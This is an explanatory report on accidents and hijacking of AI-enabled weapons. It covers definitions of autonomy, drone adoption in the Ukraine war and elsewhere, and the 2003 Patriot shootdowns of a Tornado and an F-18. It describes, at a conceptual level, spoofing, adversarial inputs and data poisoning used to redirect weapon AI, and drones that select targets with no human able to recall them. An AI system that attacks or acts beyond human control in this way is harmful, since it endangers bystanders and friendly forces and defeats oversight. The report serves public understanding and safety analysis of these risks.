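# Accidents and hijacking of AI-enabled weapons

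## What counts as an AI-enabled weapon, an accident and a hijacking?

An AI-enabled weapon uses artificial intelligence (AI) for at least one function, such as navigation, tracking or target recognition. Armed forces have had automated weapons for decades, but AI has recently spread to cheap drones and the software that directs them. In Ukraine, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

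The two safety questions about AI-enabled weapons are how often they will harm the wrong people by accident and whether an outsider could take control of one and use it against its owner. The answers depend a good deal on definitions, and soldiers, lawyers and journalists use words like "autonomous" and "accident" quite differently.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation means that a machine carries out a task by itself, in a way its designers fixed beforehand. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. AI is a way of building a weapon's software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI as an engineered system that pursues objectives set by people, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, learns from data and improves its own behaviour.

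A weapon can have autonomy without any AI in that sense. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships against incoming missiles since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Air-defence weapons of this kind generally run on simple, hand-written rules. *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that had human-supervised autonomous modes.

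A drone may use AI to fly to its destination while a person watches the camera, picks the target and gives the order to fire. The operator still decides whether to attack when AI is used for navigation, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose view was reported in a November 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The article's Arabic title means "Who decides to open fire?"

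Last-mile autonomy is close to the border between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons. Software takes over the final approach to a target that a person has already chosen, often because the radio link is likely to fail near the target. The weapon is nominally not autonomous, because a person selected the target. But if the chosen vehicle passes behind some trees and the software locks on to a similar one that comes out the other side, the software has selected a target, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

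How much a weapon depends on its AI also matters. An AI-centric weapon is one that could not do its main job without AI. A drone that has to find its own targets by image recognition is AI-centric, but a guided missile with a learned navigation aid may not be, because it may still mostly work without the aid.

Decision-support systems are software that analyses intelligence or proposes targets while a person decides. Sari distinguishes them from autonomous weapons because they inform a decision to use force but do not apply it themselves, so the legal rules on weapons cover only autonomous weapons. The CSIS analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and commands drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon, because it can "select and engage" as well as any munition can. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions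 Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that updating the definitions would be enough. This disagreement matters little for the study of accidents, because a bad recommendation that a person approves can kill the same people as a bad choice by a drone. Decision-support systems therefore belong in the inquiry even if they are not weapons.

### Two official definitions

Most writers start from two definitions of an autonomous weapon, one from the ICRC, the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, and one from the US Department of Defense. The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by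 an ...".

The two definitions are nearly identical. Both depend on what the weapon does after someone activates it, and neither mentions AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds the same core in the definition used by Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation critical of these weapons, and notes that it is broad enough to include mundane systems that are decades old. The 2012 US definition used the phrase "human operator", and the 2023 revision dropped the word "human". This worried some commentators, but the change seems to matter very little because the new text defines an operator as "a person", as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out.

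According to the ICRC, the category matters because the person who launches the weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. This is because the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile (a description the machine can match, such as "armoured vehicle").

Sari finds no authoritative definition of what it means to "select" a target. If selecting includes the operator's choice of a category, then people and machines do it together and no weapon selects entirely alone. If it means only finding a particular instance of the category, the machine does it alone, but the definition then leaves out the human choice that started the process. Sari would put less weight on the verbs and more on how the operator and system divide the work.

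The US directive is more precise on this point than the ICRC's sentence. Its glossary limits target selection to identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. So an officer who sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a certain valley has not selected a target under this definition, and the drone that finds one is autonomous. The directive also classes a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, whereas the ICRC's sentence is unclear about whether a supervisor who could have stopped the weapon but didn't has intervened.

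The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. This class includes missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures which make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker activates. Two identical missiles could therefore be classified differently because their crews use them differently. The Department of Defense also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate". The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities.

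These terms may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days of 5 June 2026, though no revised text seems to have come out.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role rather than the weapon. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches the weapon and can stop an attack. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody can approve or stop it.

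*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy directive, which requires senior officials to review some kinds of autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop and field them. Officials still use the phrase. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same report describes new US targeting doctrine that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine concerns future systems and the official does not define "critical".

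The bigger problem is that a label such as "in the loop" describes a person's place in the process but not how much control they have. Someone who must approve every strike, with two seconds for each and only the machine's summary to rely on, is in the loop but has almost no control. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds, with exceptions for time-critical defence. It warns that without a few seconds to think, the operator becomes a rubber stamp. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can persist even when the operator has more than five seconds.

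Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that, besides having time, the user must understand both the weapon and the surroundings in which it operates. The article also rejects the idea that human input at an earlier stage can replace control during use. This point is disputed. A commander who restricts a weapon to attacking warships in an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes arguably does more to protect bystanders than a tired operator who approves strikes over a town. The article includes such limits in its list of controls, but as part of a combination.

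Outsiders often can't tell which label fits. Public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

### What makes it an accident

In this report, an accident is an unintended engagement or any other unintended harm that a weapon causes. An unintended engagement is an attack on something or someone that the commander did not mean to attack. One kind is friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement in almost the same way, but also includes harm around a target that exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted within those limits are not accidents.

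A deliberate unlawful attack is not an accident either. If a commander sends a drone to kill civilians and it does, the weapon has worked as intended. Recklessness is harder to classify. If someone sets the target profile to "any vehicle on this road", knowing that farmers use the road, a farmer's death is hardly an accident, because the weapon hit a target that matched the profile.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but people who do so can still make reasonable mistakes. Suppose a commander checks the footage and the intelligence, concludes that a building is a headquarters, and destroys what turns out to be a clinic. He meant to hit that building, and the weapon went where he sent it. His error was in believing it was a headquarters. When a person instead gives the weapon only a description of a target, he has no individual object in mind. If the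 machine then attacks something it wrongly takes to fit the description, the strike is an accident, because he never meant to attack that object.

A similar problem arises in law. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found a target.

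Harmless malfunctions are the easiest cases to exclude. A drone that loses its camera and drops into an empty field has failed but hurt nobody. Such failures may be useful warnings, but counting them as accidents would make the total much larger.

Three terms for causes come up often. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. A common-cause failure is one flaw that makes many units fail together, which is a concern for a fleet running the same software. In the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory, a normal accident is one to be expected in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly.

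### What an attacker gains

The directive lists human error, software bugs, jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of a "failure". This broad definition makes sense for engineers, who have to design against all of them, and the directive's safety requirements cover both unintended engagements and interference by "unauthorized parties". But calling something a "failure" doesn't show who was responsible, because the term covers both a drone that goes wrong by accident and one that an enemy misdirects.

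Jamming and hijacking are easier to tell apart by what the attacker gains. Jamming drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot use it. The operator loses the video or the controls, or the drone loses its satellite position, but the attacker does not gain control of the drone. According to CSIS, most of today's uncrewed systems then fall or drift off course.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. It gives the attacker influence over the information the weapon acts on. An attacker can make a drone wander by feeding it a crude false position, and might bring it down at a chosen place with an accurate one. Capture gives the attacker physical possession of the weapon, to study and perhaps repair and reuse, but usually after it has left the fight.

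Hijacking means gaining enough control over a weapon to decide where it goes or what it attacks. Hijacking is a result, while jamming and spoofing are methods, so a single event can be both a spoofing and a hijacking. The hijacker may be anyone other than the weapon's owner, including the enemy, another state, an armed group, an insider or a supplier.

AI makes possible some attacks that fit this scheme less neatly. An adversarial input is an image, object or signal designed to make an AI model err. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves. An attacker who uses either method may never access the weapon's controls. An attack that only makes the weapon miss its target is deception, which armies have always practised, but it counts as a hijacking if the attacker can reliably choose what the weapon hits instead.

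### Three invented cases

Suppose a drone searching an area by itself for missile launchers mistakes a farm truck for one and attacks it. This is an accident, called an unintended engagement, and it isn't a hijacking because no third party is involved. Now suppose an operator sees the truck on a screen, takes reasonable care, judges it to be a launcher, and uses last-mile autonomy to hit it. This is a mistake of war by the operator rather than an accident, because the software worked as intended. An intermediate case is one where decision-support software labels the truck a launcher and a person agrees. It seems right to call this an accident too, because the error began in the software, though the person's share in the error grows with the time and information they had.

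**A jammed drone falls on its own side's trench.** This is an accident with a hostile cause, because the enemy meant only to disable the drone, not to hit the trench. "Unintended engagement" is the wrong term, since the drone never selected or attacked the trench. It would be a hijacking only if the enemy could predict where the drone would come down and timed the jamming to put it there, because the enemy would then be deciding where it goes.

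**A drone receives a false position and strikes its own side.** If the attacker calculated the false position to make the drone hit friendly troops, this is a hijacking by spoofing. It is also an unintended engagement in the US vocabulary, because the owner's commander never meant to attack those troops. If the attacker only wanted to throw the drone off course and it happened to hit friendly troops, it is an accident that an enemy set off, like the case of the jammed drone. The wreckage might look the same in both cases. They differ in the attacker's aim and the precision of the false signal, and investigators may not be able to determine either.

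## How widely are armed forces adopting AI-enabled weapons, and why?

Armed forces now use AI in large numbers of weapons, but mostly for narrow jobs, such as steering a drone over the last few hundred metres to a target a person has picked. Weapons that look for their own targets are rarer, though both Russia and Ukraine appear to use some. The best evidence comes from their war, but even there, most figures come from defence ministries, manufacturers and unnamed officials, who all have reasons to make the technology look successful.

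### How last-mile autonomy works

Most of the drones that Russia and Ukraine build are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching the picture from an onboard camera. Last-mile autonomy covers the final approach, where the drone flies low and hills, buildings or jamming tend to cut the radio link. A typical attack goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area. Some drones do part of this themselves, by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, a method that Euromaidan Press (2026) describes from a Ukrainian defence ministry account.
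2. The pilot spots a target on the screen, sometimes with help from recognition software.
3. The pilot marks the target, and the software locks on by following that object from one video frame to the next.
4. The software steers the drone towards the object and keeps going if the link fails.
5. The drone hits the object and explodes, or misses.

Once the drone loses its link to the pilot, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if an ambulance stops next to the target. With last-mile autonomy, the drone is out of contact for only seconds, and the pilot has at least seen the target.

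The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module called the TFL-1, which adds this function to other firms' drones. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that it steers the drone for the final 400 to 500 metres. The company says the module costs from $150, adds 10% to 20% to a drone's price and raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, claimed a gain of two to four times in a statement carried by UNITED24 Media. RBC-Ukraine also reports that the first ten launches all hit their targets. Ten launches are too few to show much, because a module with a true hit rate of 80% would hit all ten targets about one time in nine.

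A source with less at stake is CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025. It puts the success rate at around 10% to 20% for ordinary drones and around 70% to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. These figures may still be too high, because the research relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. CSIS adds that the strikes are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect them to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

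None of these figures measures how often the software attacked the wrong target. A hit rate counts the drones that reach their target, so a drone that follows and destroys the wrong vehicle could count as a hit.

### What Ukraine and Russia use in combat

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year, according to CSIS. By August 2026 its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, and the defence ministry aimed to equip every front-line drone with such technology, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*.

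Successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The ministry gave no absolute numbers, but the total number of successful drone strikes sets an upper limit. Ukrainian drones made 105,800 successful strikes in January and 200,218 in June, according to ministry figures that Hodunova (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*. If September's total was close to June's, AI-guided strikes in January can't have exceeded about 20,000, or 19% of that month's total, and may well have been far fewer.

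People often confuse reports about drones in general with reports about AI. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September that drones account for more than 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The ministry's figure in July was around 90%. Both figures include drones that a pilot flies all the way to the target.

The Hornet is closer to a fully autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that can search an area for a target and then dive into it. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in about three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a general area over 100 miles away, and that the AI then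 directs them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

A Hornet is an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC and US definitions if nobody confirms the target before it dives. Public accounts don't establish whether anyone does. The ministry's English statement about AI guidance says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". But in the translation in LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), a human decides to "employ" the AI, which an officer could do before launch without having seen any target.

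Russia also uses last-mile autonomy routinely. Its most advanced known drone is the V2U, which CSIS called "fully autonomous" in 2026. In the same analysis, CSIS found that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can take a goal, plan a route, find a target and choose how to strike it. The V2U presumably meets the ordinary definition of an autonomous weapon but not this stricter one. A different Russian drone, which killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, also seems to have chosen its own target.

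The hardware that lets a drone pick targets is cheap. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which retail from $249, in two of the drones from the Zaporizhzhia attack, according to Hindustan Times. Ukrainian intelligence says Jetson modules have also been found in a cruise missile, a variant of the long-range Shahed drone, and the V2U. A board like this can run software that recognises a single class of object, such as fuel tanks. That is enough for a drone to pick a target, though it may pick poorly.

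Even so, the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war are far from autonomous, and all of them still need at least one human pilot, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by a former US Army aviation officer. The pilot claim is hard to reconcile with the Zaporizhzhia drones, which had no antennas for reaching an operator, unless the person who launches a drone counts as its pilot.

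### What Ukraine has tested

In September 2026 the ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle in two out of three attempts. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for procurement.

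This is a fairly low bar, since a drone that hits its target only half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The published scenario also mentions no civilian vehicles or decoys, so a pass shows that a module can follow a vehicle but not that it can identify the right target.

Ukraine has also tried AI on drones that shoot down other drones. In a combat trial that the government announced in June 2026, an operator selected an incoming Shahed with one click, and the interceptor flew to it and guided itself in, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko, quoted in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, said that interceptors that need no operator did not exist yet, although some devices had parts of the technology. Azhnyuk told the BBC that thousands could be in place by the end of 2026.

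The strongest claim about Ukrainian autonomy comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, who said that ten drones had attacked Russian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar with no human in the loop. The attack was a single test, probably in mid-2024, and became public on 10 June 2026. RBC-Ukraine, citing the technology site Ars Technica, reports that the drones flew a preset route of 3 to 5 kilometres to the front line in about ten minutes. They then switched to a mode that the developers called "Terminator", in which they searched a set area and attacked any enemy object they found. There was no video link and no recording. Piloted drones later filmed a destroyed truck and the bodies of several soldiers in the area.

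The claim is plausible, because every component of such an attack existed by then. But the evidence is weak. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so another weapon could have destroyed the truck. Nobody saw the attacks, so nobody can know what the other drones hit or whether they attacked anything they shouldn't have. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, because he now runs a company that develops automated air defences. He described the test as a one-off that did not lead to wider use.

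Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes, and it officially prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Read literally, this ban would rule out last-mile autonomy, which the government buys and promotes. The ban presumably covers only the decision to attack and allows software to steer the drone.

### The United States

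The United States has gone furthest with software that helps people choose targets. Its main system, Maven, finds objects in imagery and organises the work of strike planners. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision raised the number of targets US forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's language model, Claude, raised it to 5,000, according to Steckler. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, so the software could apparently process far more targets than they struck.

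The Pentagon has made much less progress with drones. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Most expendable drones used there cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget line of its own, and a committee of the military services picked the drones.

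The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters, is between testing and service. The Air Force ordered two competing designs into production on 17 June 2026. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, according to Hindustan Times. By late September it had received the first two for experiments and described them as semi-autonomous. One of the designs has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight. A software update could therefore change how a fleet behaves, and a flaw in the update could reach every aircraft at once.

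Much of the rest is still a plan. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. In July he ordered the creation of a single manager for the Pentagon's uncrewed systems, as Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management*. On 30 September he proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new command needs legislation, but if Congress doesn't pass any, the memo's fallback is for the secretary to delegate his existing authority.

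The Pentagon's budget request is similarly ambitious. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, began in late 2025 with $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group, according to CSIS, about 240 times as much. That is about 3.6% of the administration's total defence request of $1.5 trillion. Congress may approve much less, and much of the money would presumably go to drones with little AI.

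### China and Israel

Public evidence about China consists largely of state media reports and demonstrations. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones. A researcher at a Chinese military university said that the drones could plan their own flight paths when an enemy jammed them. Hindustan Times notes that nobody has verified this independently. Even if verified, the demonstration would show only that China is testing such swarms, not that its units have them.

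The magazine +972 and the Guardian reported that Israel uses two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate and rank targets for people to approve. The Israel Defense Forces deny using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Even a database like this would affect who gets attacked if officers relied on it without checking.

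### Jamming and the loss of recall

Jamming is probably the strongest reason to adopt AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, because an ordinary drone is of little use without its radio link. Autonomy is one of several ways around this. Both sides also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control. One such drone, from the Ukrainian maker SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter, won the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition with over $1 billion in contracts at stake, according to Steckler. Russia also uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Of these options, only autonomy works over long distances without a cable or a chain of other drones.

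Designers can arrive at a drone with no radio link to its operator through small, sensible steps. At first, the software takes over only if the link fails near the target. If the drone can also navigate by camera, it no longer needs the link on the way there. Once it can recognise targets as well, the link mostly gives the enemy a signal to jam or trace back to the operator, so leaving out the antenna makes military sense.

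Each step lengthens the time when nobody can recall the weapon. With last-mile autonomy, that time is a few seconds. In Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten drones, it was at least the ten-minute flight plus the time they spent searching. A loitering munition with a range of 200 kilometres could be out of contact for much longer if it flew without a link. In that time, friendly troops or a bus could enter the area.

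Removing the link also takes away one way an enemy might hijack the drone, but it makes accidents harder to stop.

### Other reasons for adoption

**Speed** matters most in air defence. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press, and a person steering an interceptor by hand may not react in time. This makes a strong case for automation, and because the targets are aircraft, bystanders are in less danger than in an attack on a town. But if an automated interceptor mistook a friendly aircraft for a Geran, its operator would have just as little time to notice.

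AI makes each hit **cheaper**, even if the makers' claims are exaggerated. If a module adds 10% to the price of a drone and doubles its hit rate, each hit costs 45% less. CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need only one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine without it.

One reason armed forces are adopting AI is that drones need so many people. CSIS found that one FPV attack typically takes three to six people, and Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. Soldiers cited by Steckler say a pilot needs about three months of training to become minimally effective, while CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing an air-defence battery that would let two people run 64 interceptors. They would still give the final command, but would have far less attention to give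 each interceptor. Swarms that coordinate themselves remain immature, and the chief executive of The Fourth Law, who would profit from them, called the state of the technology "overstated" in January 2026.

The Ukrainian armed forces' central aim is to **put fewer soldiers at risk**. Russia has many more soldiers, and Ukraine wants machines to replace Ukrainian soldiers in direct combat. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled all of these machines remotely. Remote control already keeps soldiers away from the front, so this aim is a reason to adopt AI mainly where jamming makes remote control unreliable or where there aren't enough operators.

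**Fear of falling behind** can drive adoption even if the other side's weapons don't work well. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement of its autonomous drones and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. The analyst Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that even disputed claims can shape what armed forces buy. The story of the ten drones could push Russia or the United States towards autonomy even if it is false.

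### What slows adoption

The obstacles to adoption are still considerable. Steckler sorts those facing the US military into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, manufacturing, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

The best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Camera navigation works best for high-flying aircraft, which can compare the ground with satellite images, while a drone flying low over a field has no equivalent reference. Troops also have to trust the software. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of a US warship delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Ukraine, which has more experience with these weapons than almost any other country, still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots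 in 2025.

Steckler expects large, expensive aircraft to have capable autonomy soon, but thinks small drones will first need significant breakthroughs in AI models, batteries and computing. Armed forces may therefore end up with many cheap drones run by human operators and far fewer large autonomous aircraft.

This forecast is reasonable for armed forces that insist on reliability, but the Zaporizhzhia drones suggest that it may be wrong for others. One of these drones apparently needed only cheap hardware and a narrow recognition model to select a target. The technical obstacles make it hard to build autonomous weapons that work well, so they will hold back careful armed forces more than careless ones.

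Some of the other barriers are already weakening. A Pentagon memo of May 2025 cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Ukraine has cut the time needed to test and approve an uncrewed system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong with a new system, "we simply stop using it". Steckler accepts this approach for cheap drones with a human operator, who can often see that a drone is misbehaving. It is much riskier for a drone with no link to an operator, because its users may learn of a fault only after it has hit something, or never. Steckler would therefore modernise testing and human oversight, not abandon them, but expects a major war with a country like China to weaken most of the barriers.

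## What went wrong with earlier automated weapons?

Accidents with older automated weapons are much better documented than those with AI-enabled drones. Armies and navies hold inquiries when they shoot down an airliner or one of their own jets, but a drone that destroys the wrong truck behind enemy lines may leave no record. The older weapons used hand-written rules rather than machine learning, and most had a trained crew watching the screen.

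### How Patriot sorts what its radar detects

The most fully documented accidents involved Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A battalion command post, the Information Coordination Center, directs a group of batteries.

The soldiers in the control station see an icon on a screen, not the aircraft or missile itself. The radar follows an object, and the computer classifies it by comparing its flight with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles, as MIT Technology Review describes. The computer also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which the battery sends out a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in 2003 had an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted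 one called Mode 4. Enemy missiles don't reply, so a missing reply counts towards classing an object as a hostile missile, even though a friendly jet with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. He argues that the logic suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify.

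The Army first instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot first defended against ballistic missiles, because people cannot manage every step of such an interception by hand. Hawley warned the Army about relying on this mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

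The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar emissions, so the crew had good reason to think they were the target. They queried the object by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, which the rules of engagement allowed as self-defence.

The jet, a Tornado starting its descent, fit Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because they were very broad, covering the many types available around the world. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq.

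IFF should have caught the error, but it failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen didn't know they needed to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, which the board counted as a contributory factor. If the whole transponder had lost power, though, it presumably couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either.

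The crew also had little chance to get a second opinion. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the machine decided to fire.

A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path would have changed and the computer would have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

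Riggs (2004), a Texas television journalist who accompanied a Patriot battalion during the war, reports in *Blue On Blue* that early rumours blamed the dead airmen for leaving their IFF off. The RAF board rejected this. US Central Command also attributed the misidentification to a failed transponder, and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board's account is more convincing because it treats the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. A broken transponder explains why the Tornado sent no IFF reply, but not why a descending jet matched the profile of a missile.

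### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders took a precaution that contributed to the next accident. They wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Patriot units had already been seeing missiles that did not exist. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create the false track of a ballistic missile, according to *Machine Failing*, Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents. Riggs saw these "ghost" missiles on the screens in Kuwait before the invasion. On one occasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre, shouted at the soldiers not to shoot, and told Riggs's team that it had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal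 Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the war, but that the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received this information.

On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F-18 over south-central Iraq. The accounts of Hawley, Riggs and The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024), which looks back at the case, together give this sequence:

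1. A Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to the battalion command post. There was no missile.
2. A second battery detected the same track and classified it the same way, which strengthened the operators' belief that the threat was real.
3. The screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on one of the batteries.
4. The tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare.
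5. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
6. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it. White was killed.

The second battery's report probably wasn't independent confirmation, although it looked like it. If interference between the radars created the track, both reports had the same cause, and more radars would have made the crews more confident without giving them better evidence.

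The Aviationist writes that the command centre authorised the launch, but Hawley writes that the director did not know, or forgot in the heat of the moment, that "ready" meant "fire". Hawley's version deserves more weight because the Army later asked his laboratory to study the accidents and his team read documents from the official inquiries.

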